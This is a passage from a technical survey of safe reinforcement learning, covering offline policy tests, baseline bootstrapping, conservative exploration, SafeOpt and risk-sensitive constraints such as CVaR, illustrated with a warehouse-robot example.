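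The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one about 0.086, roughly 12% more. With records of 2 million users, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's return. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that many records in days or weeks, which few warehouses or hospitals could do.

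*High Confidence Policy Improvement* reports much smaller numbers. With data from another company, its bootstrap version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 runs. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier test evaluated a policy proposed by a separate algorithm, while the later method searches for policies predicted to pass. In mountain car, one round of the method with the concentration inequality found an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 when it searched only mixtures with the old policy.

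The measured error rates were well below the permitted 5%. Thomas and colleagues found no errors in the marketing problem or in a small grid world, and an error rate below 0.6% in mountain car. But they repeated the marketing experiment only ten times, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence. The experiments also used a variant that keeps old test data for later tests. The proof does not strictly cover this variant, because earlier test results influence which policies the algorithm considers next. The researchers judged this effect small and the benefit of the extra data larger.

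Marketing also suits these methods because the worst possible result for a user is no clicks. Most users don't click, so the records contain many examples of the worst case. In other applications, a very bad result such as a collision may not appear in the records.

The tests assume that the future will resemble the past. Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, call that assumption typically false, particularly for digital marketing. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* gives an example from a hotel and entertainment company, where the estimated click rate of a single fixed policy fell from 10% to almost zero and then recovered over about 300,000 runs. When rates change this much, an average over all the past data predicts the next day's rate poorly. Treating the estimates as a time series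 and forecasting the next value reduced the typical error from 0.036 to 0.025. But the forecast has no confidence guarantee, and the researchers think that providing one is infeasible without further assumptions about how the environment changes.

### Using the old policy as the threshold

In these experiments, α was an estimate of the old policy's return, and that estimate has its own errors. Safe policy improvement compares the new policy directly with the baseline instead of with a fixed number.

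In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) build a model of the environment from the data, with a margin of error for every state and action. Many environments fit within those margins. A cautious planner might accept a new policy only if its worst return across these environments exceeds the baseline's best.

Comparing the new policy's worst possible return with the baseline's best is too strict a test. Suppose both policies end up in the same poorly understood state, which could be worth anything from −10 to +10, and the new policy earns 1 more on the way there. Its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the new policy fails, even though it is better by 1 in every possible environment. The baseline would also fail against itself, because its worst return is −10 and its best is +10.

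Their alternative compares the two policies within the same environment:

choose π to maximise the smallest value of [return of π in M − return of the baseline in M] over all plausible environments M.

The baseline scores 0, so the best score is never negative. If the true environment is among the plausible ones, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. In the example, the new policy scores 1, so it is chosen. As in other constrained problems, the best policy may have to choose actions at random. When different environments favor different actions, mixing them can limit how badly the policy does in any one environment.

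Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and so is computing the score of a single policy. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that assumes the model is exactly right wherever the baseline goes. In a grid problem based on customers of a website, the approximation reliably improved on the baseline, even with few samples. A policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most tests on buying and selling electricity with a battery, though those results are averages of only five runs.

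### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, object to that assumption. If the baseline sometimes tries every action, assuming that the model is right wherever the baseline goes means assuming that it is right everywhere. Their own method, SPIBB, is much simpler:

1. Count how often each action appears in the data for each state.
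2. If an action appears fewer than m times in a state, give it exactly the probability that the baseline gives it there.
3. Put the remaining probability on whichever well-sampled action looks best in the estimated model.

Suppose that at a junction the baseline turns left 50% of the time, goes straight on 30% and turns right 20%, and the data contain only two right turns. The new policy still turns right 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time, it turns left or goes straight on, whichever has the higher estimated return.

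SPIBB's guarantee has the form described earlier, with a tolerance ζ for falling short of the baseline. For S states and A actions, *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* gives the tolerance as

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/m) ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − G

where V is the largest possible size of a return and G is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. A larger m makes the first term smaller but leaves less room for improvement.

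This guarantee is extremely loose in practice, so the case for SPIBB depends on its experiments. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, where no return can exceed 1. With δ = 5% and m = 20, a value they used, the first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would mean letting the policy change an action's probability in a state only after that action had appeared there about 33 million times.

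On the grid, the baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each, and measured the average return across all the policies and across the worst 1%. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a terrible policy, sometimes even from a large data set. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky example could make a bad action look good. SPIBB's worst 1% fell below the baseline only slightly, and only when m was low and the data contained just ten recorded runs. On randomly generated problems with a very good baseline, every other method they tested fell far below the baseline in its worst 1%, while SPIBB lost much less.

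"Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping" (SPIBB) also tests a neural network version of its method on a simulated helicopter. Counting exact states is useless when every position is slightly different, so this version counts similar states. The theorem does not cover this version. Policies trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, were worse than the baseline on average, and the worst 10% of them got the lowest possible score. With m at 8 or more, SPIBB improved on the baseline both on average and in the worst 10%.

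These figures describe the worst *policies*, each scored by its average return, not the worst runs of a policy, so a policy in the top half of the results could still crash occasionally. Requiring a minimum number of examples doesn't solve the problem of rare collisions either. If driving fast down an aisle has a 2% chance of a collision, 20 examples will contain no collisions 67% of the time, and SPIBB would treat the action as well understood.

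Unlike a test on the return, copying the baseline can protect against harms that the reward leaves out. If people rarely step into a certain aisle, the data contain few examples of how to respond when someone does, so the new policy does what the careful robot would do. In common situations, however, the new policy follows the reward alone.

SPIBB handles long runs better than importance sampling does. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run, whereas SPIBB's tolerance grows only in proportion to the length if V stays fixed. But importance sampling needs no model, and its guarantees also hold for problems with infinitely many states.

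Later work relaxed SPIBB's requirements. Soft-SPIBB replaces the cut-off at m with a limit on how much the new policy can differ in total from the baseline in each state, and changes to poorly understood actions count more toward that limit. The guarantee is looser, but the policies were better in experiments. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* deals with cases where nobody can write the baseline down, such as the decisions of doctors. It estimates the baseline from how often each action appears in each state. This increases the tolerance by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, and performance dropped only slightly in its experiments. All these versions still compare policies on a single reward, but *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which Thomas wrote with Satija, Pineau and Laroche, adds separate safety constraints.

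## Staying above the threshold while still learning

Tests on old records can't justify an action that the old policy never took, so the agent eventually has to try new behaviour on the real system. *Conservative exploration* allows this as long as the agent's total reward since the start never falls far below what the baseline policy would have achieved.

### Losing at most 10%

Researchers first worked this out for *bandit* problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses from the same options and no choice affects later rounds. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a manager who wants a learning algorithm to choose what appears on a company's website. The company can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any point, but standard bandit algorithms experiment heavily at first and may lose far more than that. García and Fernández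 had already described limits on the return as a form of safety, but Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier work in reinforcement learning that enforced such a limit during learning.

Let μ₀ be the expected reward of the default option and q the share of it that the user is willing to lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex. (The bandit papers write α for this share, which is not the same thing as the threshold α.) After every round t, the options chosen so far must satisfy

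μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − q) × t × μ₀

where μ(s) is the expected reward of the option chosen in round s. This puts a threshold of α = (1 − q)μ₀ on the average expected reward per round, and the average must stay above it at every moment, not just at the end.

The left side minus the right side is the *budget*. Each round with the default option adds qμ₀ to it, and any option that earns less than (1 − q)μ₀ uses some of it up. Suppose the baseline earns 10 an episode and the user allows a 10% loss:

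| Episode | Policy | Total so far | Minimum allowed | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | baseline | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 8 | baseline | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| 9 | baseline | 90 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | trial that earns 0 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 11 | baseline | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The agent needs nine baseline episodes before it can risk one trial that might earn nothing. If it ran the trial after eight, its total reward could be 80, below the minimum of 81.

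The agent doesn't know in advance what a new option will earn, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, plans for the worst plausible case. In each round it does the following:

1. For each new option, compute a range that very probably contains its expected reward. The range is centred on the average reward so far and narrows as the agent tries the option more often.
2. Take the option with the highest upper end as the candidate. The standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), would simply choose it.
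3. Compute what the budget would be after choosing the candidate if every new option, including those already tried, earned only the lower end of its range.
4. If the result is zero or more, choose the candidate. Otherwise, choose the default option.

The range for an untried option has a lower end of 0, so the algorithm in the example must run nine baseline episodes before the first trial, even if the option would have earned 12. The algorithm repeats step 3 with the latest ranges each time, so if an option turns out to be good, its earlier trials count for more and the budget grows.

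The ranges all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they do, the budget never goes below zero.

This caution sacrifices some reward, which Wu and colleagues measure as *regret*, the total expected reward that an algorithm gives up by not choosing the best option from the start. With K new options and n rounds, the regret of ordinary UCB is of order √(nKL), where L grows only logarithmically with n. Conservative UCB adds a term of order KL/(qμ₀), which doubles when the allowed loss is halved but hardly grows with time. A simpler strategy is to choose the default option until the accumulated allowance covers anything that UCB could lose, and then run ordinary UCB. That multiplies the regret by about 1/(qμ₀), or 20 when q = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5. Wu and colleagues also prove that some extra regret of order K/(qμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the limit applies only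 at the end.

In one simulation, the default option earned 0.5 on average, the best option 0.6 and three others 0.4. With a 10% loss allowed, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as UCB. An earlier algorithm that had to meet the limit only in the final round had less regret, but it broke the limit in early rounds.

### What the budget pays for

The budget lets good performance offset a bad episode, even when low reward means harm. In the warehouse, the careful robot has an expected return of 8 per shift and the reckless one 4. If the rule allows a 10% loss relative to the careful robot, the minimum is 7.2 per shift. Each careful shift adds 0.8 to the budget and each reckless shift uses 3.2, so the rule allows one reckless shift after every four careful ones. The reckless robot collides in 10% of its shifts, so reckless collisions would occur in 2% of all shifts.

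The fast robot, which also collides, adds 2.8 to the budget per shift, more than three times as much as the careful robot, so eight fast shifts offset seven reckless ones. A learning algorithm would normally drop the reckless policy once it had enough evidence that the policy's return was low, but the safety rule doesn't require this.

A percentage limit also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Wu and colleagues assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a policy that always collides could have a return of −88. The manager could add 88 to every return so that none is negative. The careful robot would then score 96, and the minimum would be 86.4, which is −1.6 on the original scale. The reckless robot and the parked one would then pass every day without using any budget.

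A fixed margin, such as 0.8 below the baseline, avoids this problem. But if an untried policy might collide in every shift, a single trial could use up 95.2, which the robot would need 119 careful shifts to save.

### From single choices to policies

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended the budget rule to agents whose actions change the state of the environment. These changes make it harder to recover from a trial. In a bandit problem, going back to the default option always adds to the budget. But if an experiment leaves the warehouse robot with a flat battery at the far end of the building, switching back to the careful policy earns nothing until someone recharges the robot. An action can also look safe for one step but lead to a state from which no policy can stay within the limit.

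The most natural rule would be that the agent's actual reward so far must never fall below a fraction 1 − q of what the baseline would have received. Garcelon and colleagues explain that no algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best possible policy can receive low rewards by chance. If the robot's wheels slip on the first morning, its total may be too low even though it did nothing wrong. Allowing for chance would require permitting an extra shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of steps.

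Some bandit problems permit a rule about actual rewards. Wu and colleagues prove one for problems where the default option always gives the same reward, so choosing it is certain to add to the budget. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also applies the limit to the reward actually received, motivated by uses in health care and investment.

Garcelon and colleagues instead compare expected returns. When every episode has the same length and starts in the same state, their rule is

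V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − q) × k × V(baseline)

where V(π) is the expected return of policy π, and π₁ to πₖ are the policies that the agent has run so far. This is the bandit rule with policies in place of options, so the example with nine baseline episodes works in the same way. It also means that a collision doesn't use up any budget directly. It matters only if it changes the agent's estimate of how good a policy is.

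The main algorithm, CUCRL2, handles tasks that never end. It keeps a set of environment models that fit the data and finds the policy with the highest average reward in the most favourable of them. It then evaluates that policy in the least favourable model and runs it only if total reward would still stay above the threshold. Otherwise it runs the baseline policy, which still produces data for improving the models.

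CUCRL2 has regret of order √T over T steps, like the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. The number of steps on which it follows the baseline can also grow as √T, whereas for conservative bandits that number stays roughly constant. In another version, for tasks with fixed-length episodes, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

The proof for never-ending tasks assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite average time, *whatever policy it follows*. This excludes permanent damage, because a robot that has destroyed itself can't return to a working state. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration needs this assumption. In its current form, the theorem can protect a company's income while an algorithm learns, but it doesn't apply to environments where a mistake can be fatal.

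In tests on a stock-ordering problem with room for six items, the baseline earned 0.565 per step on average, and the best policy earned 0.603. Over 100 simulations of 70,000 steps each, CUCRL2 stayed within the limit for every value of q tested. The unconstrained algorithm learned faster than CUCRL2, but it often broke the limit in the first 15,000 steps, especially when q was small.

### A limit on every episode

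An agent can meet a threshold on total reward over many episodes and still do very badly in one of them. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, give the example of a robot that is learning to walk and should not suffer damage in any episode. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected return of at least α. Extra reward from earlier episodes therefore can't make up for a later policy that falls below α. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) similarly requires the expected reward in each round of a bandit problem to be at least a fixed fraction of the baseline's.

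StepMix, a 2023 algorithm, explores by blending two policies. In each state, it takes an action from the baseline with probability 1 − ρ and from a more optimistic policy with probability ρ. It uses a blend only if a pessimistic estimate of the blend's return is at least α. With little data, only a blend close to the baseline can meet this condition. As the estimates improve, the agent can use more of the optimistic policy.

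The stricter rule adds little regret. Let κ be the gap between the baseline's return and α, and Δ₀ the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, StepMix's rule adds regret proportional to Δ₀/κ², while the lowest possible extra regret under the cumulative rule is proportional to Δ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)). In the warehouse, with κ = 0.8 and Δ₀ = 2, the first expression is 3.5 times the second. Earlier algorithms that enforced a limit in every episode multiplied the whole regret by 1/κ.

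The rule still constrains an average. Suppose α is 7.2 and, before each shift, the robot randomly chooses the careful policy with 80% probability or the reckless one with 20%. Its expected return is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, so it satisfies the rule in every shift. It collides in 2% of shifts, as often as it would under the cumulative rule with four careful shifts for each reckless one. The stricter rule prevents the agent from using surplus return from earlier episodes to offset a policy with a very low expected return, but it doesn't ensure that a walking robot gets through every episode undamaged.

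### SafeOpt and smooth performance

Budget rules treat an untried option as if it could be as bad as possible. If similar options usually give similar results, the agent can be less pessimistic and judge an untried option by similar ones it has tried. For example, a robot that works well at 1 metre per second will probably work about as well at 1.05. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea in an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the best setting of a system without trying any whose expected performance is below α.

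SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the user already knows to be safe. It models performance as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After some trials, the model gives every setting x an estimated performance m(x) and a standard deviation s(x), which is small near the settings already tried and grows with distance. The *lower confidence bound* is

m(x) − β s(x)

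where β determines how cautious the algorithm is.

Suppose α is 7 and β is 2. A speed slightly above the tested ones has an estimated return of 8.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so its lower bound is 7.6 and the robot may try it. A much higher speed has a higher estimated return, 8.5, but a standard deviation of 1. Its lower bound is 6.5, so the robot can't try it until trials at intermediate speeds have reduced the uncertainty enough.

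Each round of SafeOpt has four steps:

1. Find all the settings that the model can certify as safe. In the original version, the algorithm starts from the lower bound at a setting already certified, subtracts the largest possible fall in performance over the distance to the new one, and checks that the result is still at least α.
2. Among these, pick out the settings that might be the best and the settings that, if they turned out well, would allow the algorithm to certify new ones.
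3. Try whichever of these settings is the most uncertain.
4. Update the model with the result.

The second group in step 2 makes SafeOpt different from an ordinary search limited to safe settings. Sui and colleagues also tested such a search, and it sometimes got stuck because it never tried mediocre settings near the threshold whose results would have shown that better settings were safe.

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe, and that after enough trials it comes within a chosen error of the best setting it can reach safely. That may not be the best setting overall. For example, if medium speeds perform below the threshold and high speeds are excellent, SafeOpt will never find the high speeds, because it would have to try the medium ones first.

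In a test with film ratings, the threshold was the average rating. SafeOpt very rarely recommended a film below it, while a standard method quickly did. Another test used recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, with the aim of finding electrical stimulation patterns that maximised leg muscle activity. Bad patterns are often painful, so Sui and colleagues required muscle activity to stay above a threshold. They did not measure pain separately, so a pattern that caused both pain and strong muscle activity would have counted as safe.

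### Tuning a flying robot

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) was the first paper to use this approach on a real robot, a small drone with four propellers called a quadrotor. The drone's controller had two adjustable numbers, called gains, which determined how strongly it corrected errors in position and speed. In each trial the drone had five seconds to move 1 metre, and its performance score fell with tracking error, excess motion and control effort.

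The safety requirement was a threshold on that score. Berkenkamp and colleagues reasoned that an unstable drone usually scores much worse than a stable one if the trial is long enough, so a controller that scores above the threshold is likely to be stable. A reward threshold is better justified here than in the warehouse example, because an unstable controller tends to do badly in every trial, while the fast robot has a perfect day 98% of the time.

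The algorithm started from a stable but poor controller and chose among 10,000 combinations of gains, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The researchers set the threshold 5% below the initial controller's score, because a threshold equal to that score would not have let the algorithm certify any neighbouring controllers as safe. They also used the model's lower bound on performance, with β = 2, in place of a limit on how fast performance can change.

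In 30 trials, none of the controllers scored below the threshold, and the final one was fast and smooth. An ordinary optimiser would have started with an unstable controller. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one optimisation of two numbers on one drone. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about how quickly performance changes with the gains. The researchers chose these assumptions by hand before the trials and acknowledge that the true function may be difficult to describe perfectly. If the model is too smooth, it will underestimate the uncertainty about untried controllers.

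A year later, the same three researchers stopped using one score for both safety and performance. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) point out that a controller with high gains can have a low average tracking error while overshooting its target and breaking limits on the control inputs. Such a controller would pass a threshold on its performance score.

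Their new algorithm, SafeOpt-MC, measures performance and each safety requirement separately. A safety measurement could be the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a trial, for example, which records the most dangerous moment instead of averaging it with the rest. The algorithm models each measurement with uncertainty and tries a controller only if the lower bounds for *all* the safety measurements are acceptable. A brilliant performance can't make up for a near miss. The guarantee has the same form as before: with probability at least 1 − δ, every controller tried meets every requirement, provided that the smoothness assumptions hold. (Separate harm signals have problems of their own, such as deciding what to measure.)

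Berkenkamp and colleagues also explain that, in practice, a fixed β roughly limits the chance of a failure in each trial, not over the whole series. The risk therefore adds up over many trials, as it does when a company repeats an offline test every week. The theory avoids this by making β grow with the number of trials, but they warn that the resulting bounds may be too cautious for real experiments.

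### Keeping a cost limit in every episode

SafeOpt learns how performance depends on a few settings. A policy with a neural network has far too many settings for that, so recent work models the environment itself and predicts what a new policy would do in it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which requires every policy the agent runs to keep its expected cost within d, uses many random models of the environment:

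1. Start from a rough model of the robot with a known bound on its error, and draw M random models around it.
2. Before each episode, adjust each model so that its predictions stay within the range that the data support.
3. Among the policies whose expected cost is below d, with a small margin, in *every*, one of the M models, choose the policy with the highest expected reward that would also take the robot through sufficiently uncertain situations.
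4. Run the policy for one episode, add the data and repeat. When no safe policy would teach the agent enough, stop exploring and choose the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the limit holds for every policy from the first episode to the last. The proof relies on M, the number of random models, being large enough that at least one of them is very likely to be close to the real environment. A policy that is safe in all of the models is then safe in the real environment too. The required number can be very large because it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With four state variables, an error bound of 2 in the paper's units and δ = 5%, the formula requires at least 9,000 models. The experiments used far fewer models than the theory requires.

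The agent must also know enough at the start to identify at least one policy that exceeds the threshold by a margin in every environment compatible with its prior knowledge. According to the paper, without such knowledge nobody can certify any policy as safe, so the problem has no solution. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee of a good final policy covers only the policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones.

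In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that checked only the average model, instead of many models, broke the limit in both tasks.

The researchers also taught a remote-controlled car to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Because the cost limit applied to the expected total, a rare hard crash could count the same as frequent light contact. In three repetitions, the car started with a policy learned from recorded drives and improved on it while staying within the limit. Checking only the average prediction led to higher costs. The car experiment used a set of neural networks in place of Gaussian processes, so the safety theorem doesn't cover it.

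## Average reward and rare disasters

A threshold on the expected return applies to the average over all runs, and a policy can keep a good average while failing badly now and then. García and Fernández illustrate this with a small problem that Matthias Heger published in 1994. It has three states and two policies to choose from:

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
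| Steady | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

The steady policy earns the same in every run. The risky one earns 1 more on average, but its worst run is 267 below its average. An agent that maximises expected return picks the risky policy. As in the warehouse, no threshold on expected return changes that choice.

The warehouse robot's fast policy has the same defect. It averages 10 per shift, above the threshold of 8, but its worst 5% of shifts average 0.4 × (−88) + 0.6 × 12 = −28, because two fifths of them contain a collision.

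### Limits on bad runs

Instead of the average, a user can limit the worst possible return, the variance of the returns, the chance of a bad run, or the average of the worst runs. For the warehouse policies, these come out as follows:

| Measure | Careful | Fast | Reckless | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Worst return | 8 | −88 | −86 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 196 | 900 | 0 |
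| Chance of a return of at least 8 | 100% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| Average of the worst 5% of shifts | 8 | −28 | −86 | 0 |

All of these are calculated from the same reward, so a limit on bad runs can catch a harm that the average hides, but not one that the reward leaves out.

The *worst-case criterion* ranks policies by the lowest return each could produce, however unlikely. It ranks the reckless robot above the fast one because the reckless robot makes two more deliveries in a shift with a collision, even though it collides in five times as many shifts. The criterion also works badly when nothing is perfectly safe. If the careful robot had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, its worst return would be 8 − 100 = −92, the lowest in the table, and the parked robot would rank first.

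Heger's learning algorithm for this criterion stores an estimate Q for each state and action, and updates it after every step to

the smaller of Q(s, a) and r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state).

An estimate can fall but never rise, so a single unlucky run can make the agent avoid an action permanently. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the algorithm in 2003 on a grid with a cliff and found that its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. Gaskett's version blends the best and worst next actions. With equal weight on both, it was just as pessimistic, although the agent sometimes reached the goal.

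A *variance limit* requires Var(R) to stay below some number. A limit of 100 would exclude both the fast and the reckless robot. But variance counts unusually high rewards the same way as unusually low ones: a robot that earned 8 in most shifts and 108 in 2% of them would have the same variance as the fast robot. A robot that collided in every shift would have a variance of 0. García and Fernández add that variance can understate very severe but very unlikely events, and that finding the policy with the best mix of mean and variance is NP-hard in general.

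A *chance constraint* on the return limits how often a run may fall short:

P(R ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε

With α = 8, the fast robot passes at ε = 5% but fails at ε = 1%. Tossing a coin before each shift to choose between the careful and fast policies would pass even at ε = 1%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends this type of limit when there is a well-defined failure, such as hitting an obstacle. But the limit counts bad runs without measuring how bad they are. If the penalty for a collision were 10,000 instead of 100, the fast robot would still pass at ε = 5%, despite an expected return of −188.

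*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does measure how bad they are, because it is the average return over the worst given share of runs. For a share q, it equals the highest value that

ν − (1/q) × E[max(ν − R, 0)]

can take for any number ν. For the fast robot with q = 5%, the best choice is ν = 12. The shortfall below 12 is 100 in 2% of shifts, or 2 on average, so CVaR is 12 − 2/0.05 = −28. The formula is useful because it turns an average over the worst runs into an ordinary expectation with one extra number to adjust, which standard learning methods can handle.

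The user has to choose q as well as the limit. Over the worst 1% of shifts the fast robot averages −88, but over the worst half it averages 8, which would satisfy the original threshold. A CVaR limit also restricts how often collisions happen without ruling them out. Suppose the worst 5% of shifts must average at least 0. The manager could then use the fast policy in about one shift in five, chosen at random, and the careful policy in the rest. That would raise the expected return from 8 to about 8.4, with a collision in about 0.4% of shifts.

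CVaR is also harder to estimate than a mean. With a thousand shifts, an estimate for the worst 5% uses only fifty of them, so collisions missing from the records distort it even more than they distort the mean.

The manager could instead set *limits at every step*, requiring every reward to be at least −1 with certainty. That would exclude any policy with a chance of a collision, however many deliveries it made. The manager would have to give up the fast robot's extra 2 points per shift. Meeting the limit would also require knowing, before each action, that the action can't cause a collision. Small harms would still be allowed, because a robot that loses 0.5 for each scraped shelf could scrape a thousand of them without breaking the limit.

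A limit on the *expected* reward at each step is much weaker. Over a shift of 1,000 steps, the fast robot's collision risk lowers its expected reward by an average of only about 0.002 per step.

### Bad luck and uncertain models

García and Fernández distinguish two reasons why a return may be lower than expected. The environment may be random, so even a policy whose risks are fully known has bad runs. Or the model of the environment may be wrong.

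Their survey includes a constraint that looks almost the same as the chance constraint above but deals with errors in the model:

P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε

Here the expected return is itself uncertain, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Suppose the manager believes there is a 96% chance that the fast robot collides in 2% of shifts and a 4% chance that it collides in 10%. Its expected return is either 10 or 2, so it reaches α = 8 with 96% probability and satisfies the constraint at ε = 5%. After enough shifts, the manager will know the true rate. If it is 2%, the constraint holds with certainty, but the robot still collides about once every fifty shifts.

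The tests on old records and the rules for cautious exploration described earlier mostly protect against this second kind of error. So does *robust* planning, which takes a set of plausible models and maximises the lowest expected return across them. The "worst case" is therefore the worst model, not the worst shift. If the fast robot's collision rate could be anything from 1% to 3%, its lowest expected return is 12 − 3 = 9, so it passes.

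The two kinds of caution can still lead to the same policy. García and Fernández cite proofs that maximising a certain exponential function of the return, which penalises variation between runs, is equivalent to planning for the worst model in a suitable set.

### How the constraints are related

Wachi and colleagues also work out which of the seven formulations in their survey are special cases of others:

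| What the constraint limits | How it applies | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of a run | on average | special case of changing limits on average cost per step |
| Number of steps in unsafe states | on average | special case of changing limits on average cost per step |
| Cost at each step, with changing limits | on average | most general of the constraints on averages |
| Entering an unsafe state at any time | with a limited probability | a constraint on an average can stand in for it |
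| Total cost of a run | in every run | special case of changing limits in every run |
| Cost at each step, with one fixed limit | in every run | special case of changing limits in every run |
| Cost at each step, with changing limits | in every run | most general of the constraints on every run |

"In every run" means with probability 1. The *remaining budget* turns a limit on the total cost into a limit on each step. If a run may cost at most 10 and has cost 7 so far, the next step may cost at most 3. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within 10 exactly when every step stays within the remaining budget.

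This argument would fail if the return counted both deliveries and collisions, because a run could fall below the threshold and then rise back above it through later deliveries.

The user can't write down changing limits as fixed numbers in advance, because the limit for each step depends on the run's accumulated cost. The agent has to keep track of the limit itself, which qualifies the claim that constraints of this kind are the most general.

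Wachi and colleagues note that constraints on every run usually give more safety but less reward than constraints on averages, and that the right choice depends on the application. In practice, it also depends on the available software, because the main open-source packages mostly support limits on the total cost, either on average or in every run.

### Tightening an average

An average can stand in for a probability because a run that enters an unsafe state spends at least one step there. The probability of an unsafe run is therefore never higher than the expected number of unsafe steps. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use this to turn one type of constraint into the other. If a run has T + 1 steps and at most a share δ of runs may be unsafe, it is enough to require that

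the average share of safe steps is at least 1 − δ/(T + 1).

For a shift of 1,000 steps and δ = 1%, the robot must spend 99.999% of its steps safely, which allows an average of 0.01 unsafe steps per shift. If a collision takes up one step, that permits a collision in 1% of shifts, as intended. But if the danger is a forbidden area that takes 50 steps to cross, the robot could enter it in only 0.02% of shifts, so the tightened constraint would be fifty times stricter than the user asked for.

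Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost by tightening is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the tightened problem. This bound can be very loose. When the reward counts only deliveries, the multiplier in the warehouse is 200 per collision, but one unsafe step changes the share of safe steps by only a thousandth, so λ is 200,000. The bound then allows a loss of nearly 2,000 deliveries per shift, although the actual loss is zero if each collision takes up one step.

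They prefer to constrain the probability of staying safe directly, although this makes learning harder. Their basic method scores a run 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise, then uses that score to set how strongly to reinforce the run's actions. A run with any unsafe step therefore adds nothing to the safety part of the update. An improved version estimates the probability of staying safe from each step onward, so the agent can learn from the safe part of a run that later goes wrong.

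### Adding the cost so far to the state

Suppose the manager accepts up to three scraped shelves per shift. If the policy depends only on the robot's position and surroundings, the robot has to drive the same way whether it has scraped three shelves or none. If the state also includes the number of scrapes, the robot can drive quickly at first and slow down after the third scrape.

Counting also makes the problem learnable by standard methods, which need a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A penalty for the fourth scrape meets this requirement only if the state includes the number of earlier scrapes, which makes the set of states larger. The method of Yu and colleagues for tasks that never end uses the same technique.

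Chow and colleagues used it for both chance constraints and CVaR limits. In one of their tests, a buyer had up to 20 steps to make a purchase. At each step the price doubled with 65% probability and otherwise halved, and waiting cost 0.1. One version of the problem allowed at most 5% of runs to cost 3 or more, while another required the worst 5% of runs to cost at most 3 on average. These are the results over 10,000 simulated runs for policies with the running cost in their state, next to a policy trained without a limit:

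| Limit during training | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.113 | 3.331 |
| Chance constraint | 1.817 | 4.006 |
| CVaR limit | 1.343 | 2.208 |

The chance constraint worked as intended, lowering the cost that 95% of runs stayed within from 3.22 to 2.30. But the worst 5% of runs cost more than with no limit, because making a bad run less bad does not help satisfy the constraint. The CVaR limit cut the cost of those runs by a third and raised the average cost by 21%.

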